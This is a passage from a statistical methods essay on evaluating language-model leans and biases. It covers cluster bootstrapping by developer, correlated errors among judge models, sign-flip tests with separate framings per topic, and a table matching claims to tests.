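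A cluster bootstrap gives intervals that allow for this. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, used one to account for questions that shared a source. It drew 489 sources with replacement from the original 489, kept all the questions from each source together, recalculated its results, and repeated this 10,000 times. It used the same draws for every model, so comparisons between models stayed paired.

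In the invented study, the developers would be the clusters. Each draw would include all of a developer's models and all 48 of their contexts, and the analyst would recalculate the four average covariances each time. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates would form the interval.

If topics are resampled as well, a draw may include savings twice, and the two copies must still count as the same topic. Otherwise, pairs that share a topic would enter the group of pairs that should share nothing, and the common factor would appear too large.

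With only five developers, even the bootstrap is unreliable, because five clusters are too few to estimate how much developers vary. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that tests on panels of 11 to 20 models can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time at a nominal 5% level. There may not be 50 developers of base models with independent training data and methods, so a strong claim about base models in general may not yet be possible.

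Related models are still useful in a hierarchical model, which can split variation in the common factor into differences between developers and differences between models from the same developer. This split tests the shared-recipe explanation, which also applied to the alignment factor.

Judge models lose independence in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and treating their votes as independent could change the conclusion of a statistical test.

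*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were worth 1.6 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because the calculation uses the models' votes instead of their errors. Good judges will agree about packages that really differ, and this agreement lowers the estimate.

For the stories and transcripts in the invented study, two judges from different developers would be better than one judge with two prompts. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

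### Testing a single model

An analyst with only one model has to rely on the mean signed residual. Say that a base model leans towards caution on all 12 topics, by an average of 0.04. Of the 4,096 sign patterns in the sign-flip test introduced for coin flips, only the observed one and its mirror image give a mean this far from zero, so

p = 2/4,096 = 0.0005.

This holds regardless of how large the leans are. If the smallest of the 12 leans had been in the opposite direction, p would have been 0.001. At least six topics are needed to reach p < 0.05, since five leaning in the same direction give p = 2/32 = 0.06.

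The test assumes that unrelated biases are equally likely to point either way and that the topics are independent. Balanced targets, swapped labels and a scoring direction chosen in advance help to meet the first assumption, but a format that pushes every topic the same way breaks the second.

Assume that this model has no general lean, and that the topic, framing and specific effects within it are as large as the components above. If the analyst puts all 12 topics into one framing, the framing's effect shifts all 12 residuals together, and a nominal 5% test will find a significant lean about 39% of the time. Averaging each topic over the same four framings reduces this only to 29%, because the average framing effect still shifts every topic. A sign-flip test on the four framing averages would be valid, but its p-value can't go below 2/16 = 0.125, even when all four averages have the same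 sign.

A better design gives each of the 12 topics a different framing. No two residuals then share a topic effect or a framing effect, so the sign-flip test is valid again. With 200 answers per context, the standard error of the mean lean is √(33.5/12) × 0.01 ≈ 0.017. This is slightly smaller than the 0.018 from crossing 12 topics with four framings, and it takes a quarter as many answers. However, the analyst can no longer tell topic effects from framing effects.

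The lean of 0.04 would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, but a lean of 0.02 would be only 1.2. Detecting the smaller lean with 80% power would take nearly 70 such pairings. This design also doesn't remove the effect of a method that all the framings share, such as using one judge model to score every answer.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) provides a real example of residuals with the same sign. Four post-trained models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered a depression questionnaire as people from 120 demographic groups, 30 times per group in each of two framings. One framing was written like a clinician's notes and the other like a self-description. Compared with a US health survey, the models overstated depression in every group with a benchmark, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24.

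Keough averaged the 30 answers in each cell before running any tests. Treating all 28,800 responses as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. Accounting for similarity between cells from the same model or the same group widened the standard errors by a further factor of 1.8 to 4.7.

A simple pull towards the middle of the scale does not fit the pattern either. It should raise scores most in the groups with the lowest real scores, but the models overstated depression by 2.8 points in the high-income group, whose real average was 2.2, and by 5.5 in the low-income group, whose real average was 4.3. But all the questions concerned one topic and used the same numeric format, so any evidence the residuals give for a general lean comes from a single topic, however consistent they were across groups.

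### Matching claims to tests

The table lists the claims such a study can make, ordered from easiest to hardest to establish. The last column gives the explanations that each null distribution leaves untested.

| Claim | Statistic | Null distribution | Rival explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misses a target | Residual in one context | Sampling noise around the target | Label preference, wording, shrinkage, skewed training text |
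| A model reacts in a stable way to one context | Specific component, from two independent sets of answers | Simulated data without specific effects | Stored copies of answers, quirks of one wording |
| Models that lean on one topic lean on others in the same framing | Average covariance of pairs that share only a framing | Models shuffled separately in each context | Response bias and other method variance |
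| Models have views on a topic that survive a change of framing | Covariance of pairs that share only a topic, minus that of pairs that share neither | Simulated data without topic effects | Differences in what the models' training text says about the topic |
| Models differ in a lean that crosses topics and framings | Average covariance of pairs that share neither | Simulated data with topic and framing effects but no common factor | Capability, training shared within families, unequal shrinkage, a method common to all framings |
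| One model leans the same way everywhere | Mean signed residual, with a separate framing for each topic | Random sign flips | Skewed training text, unsuitable targets, a method common to all framings |
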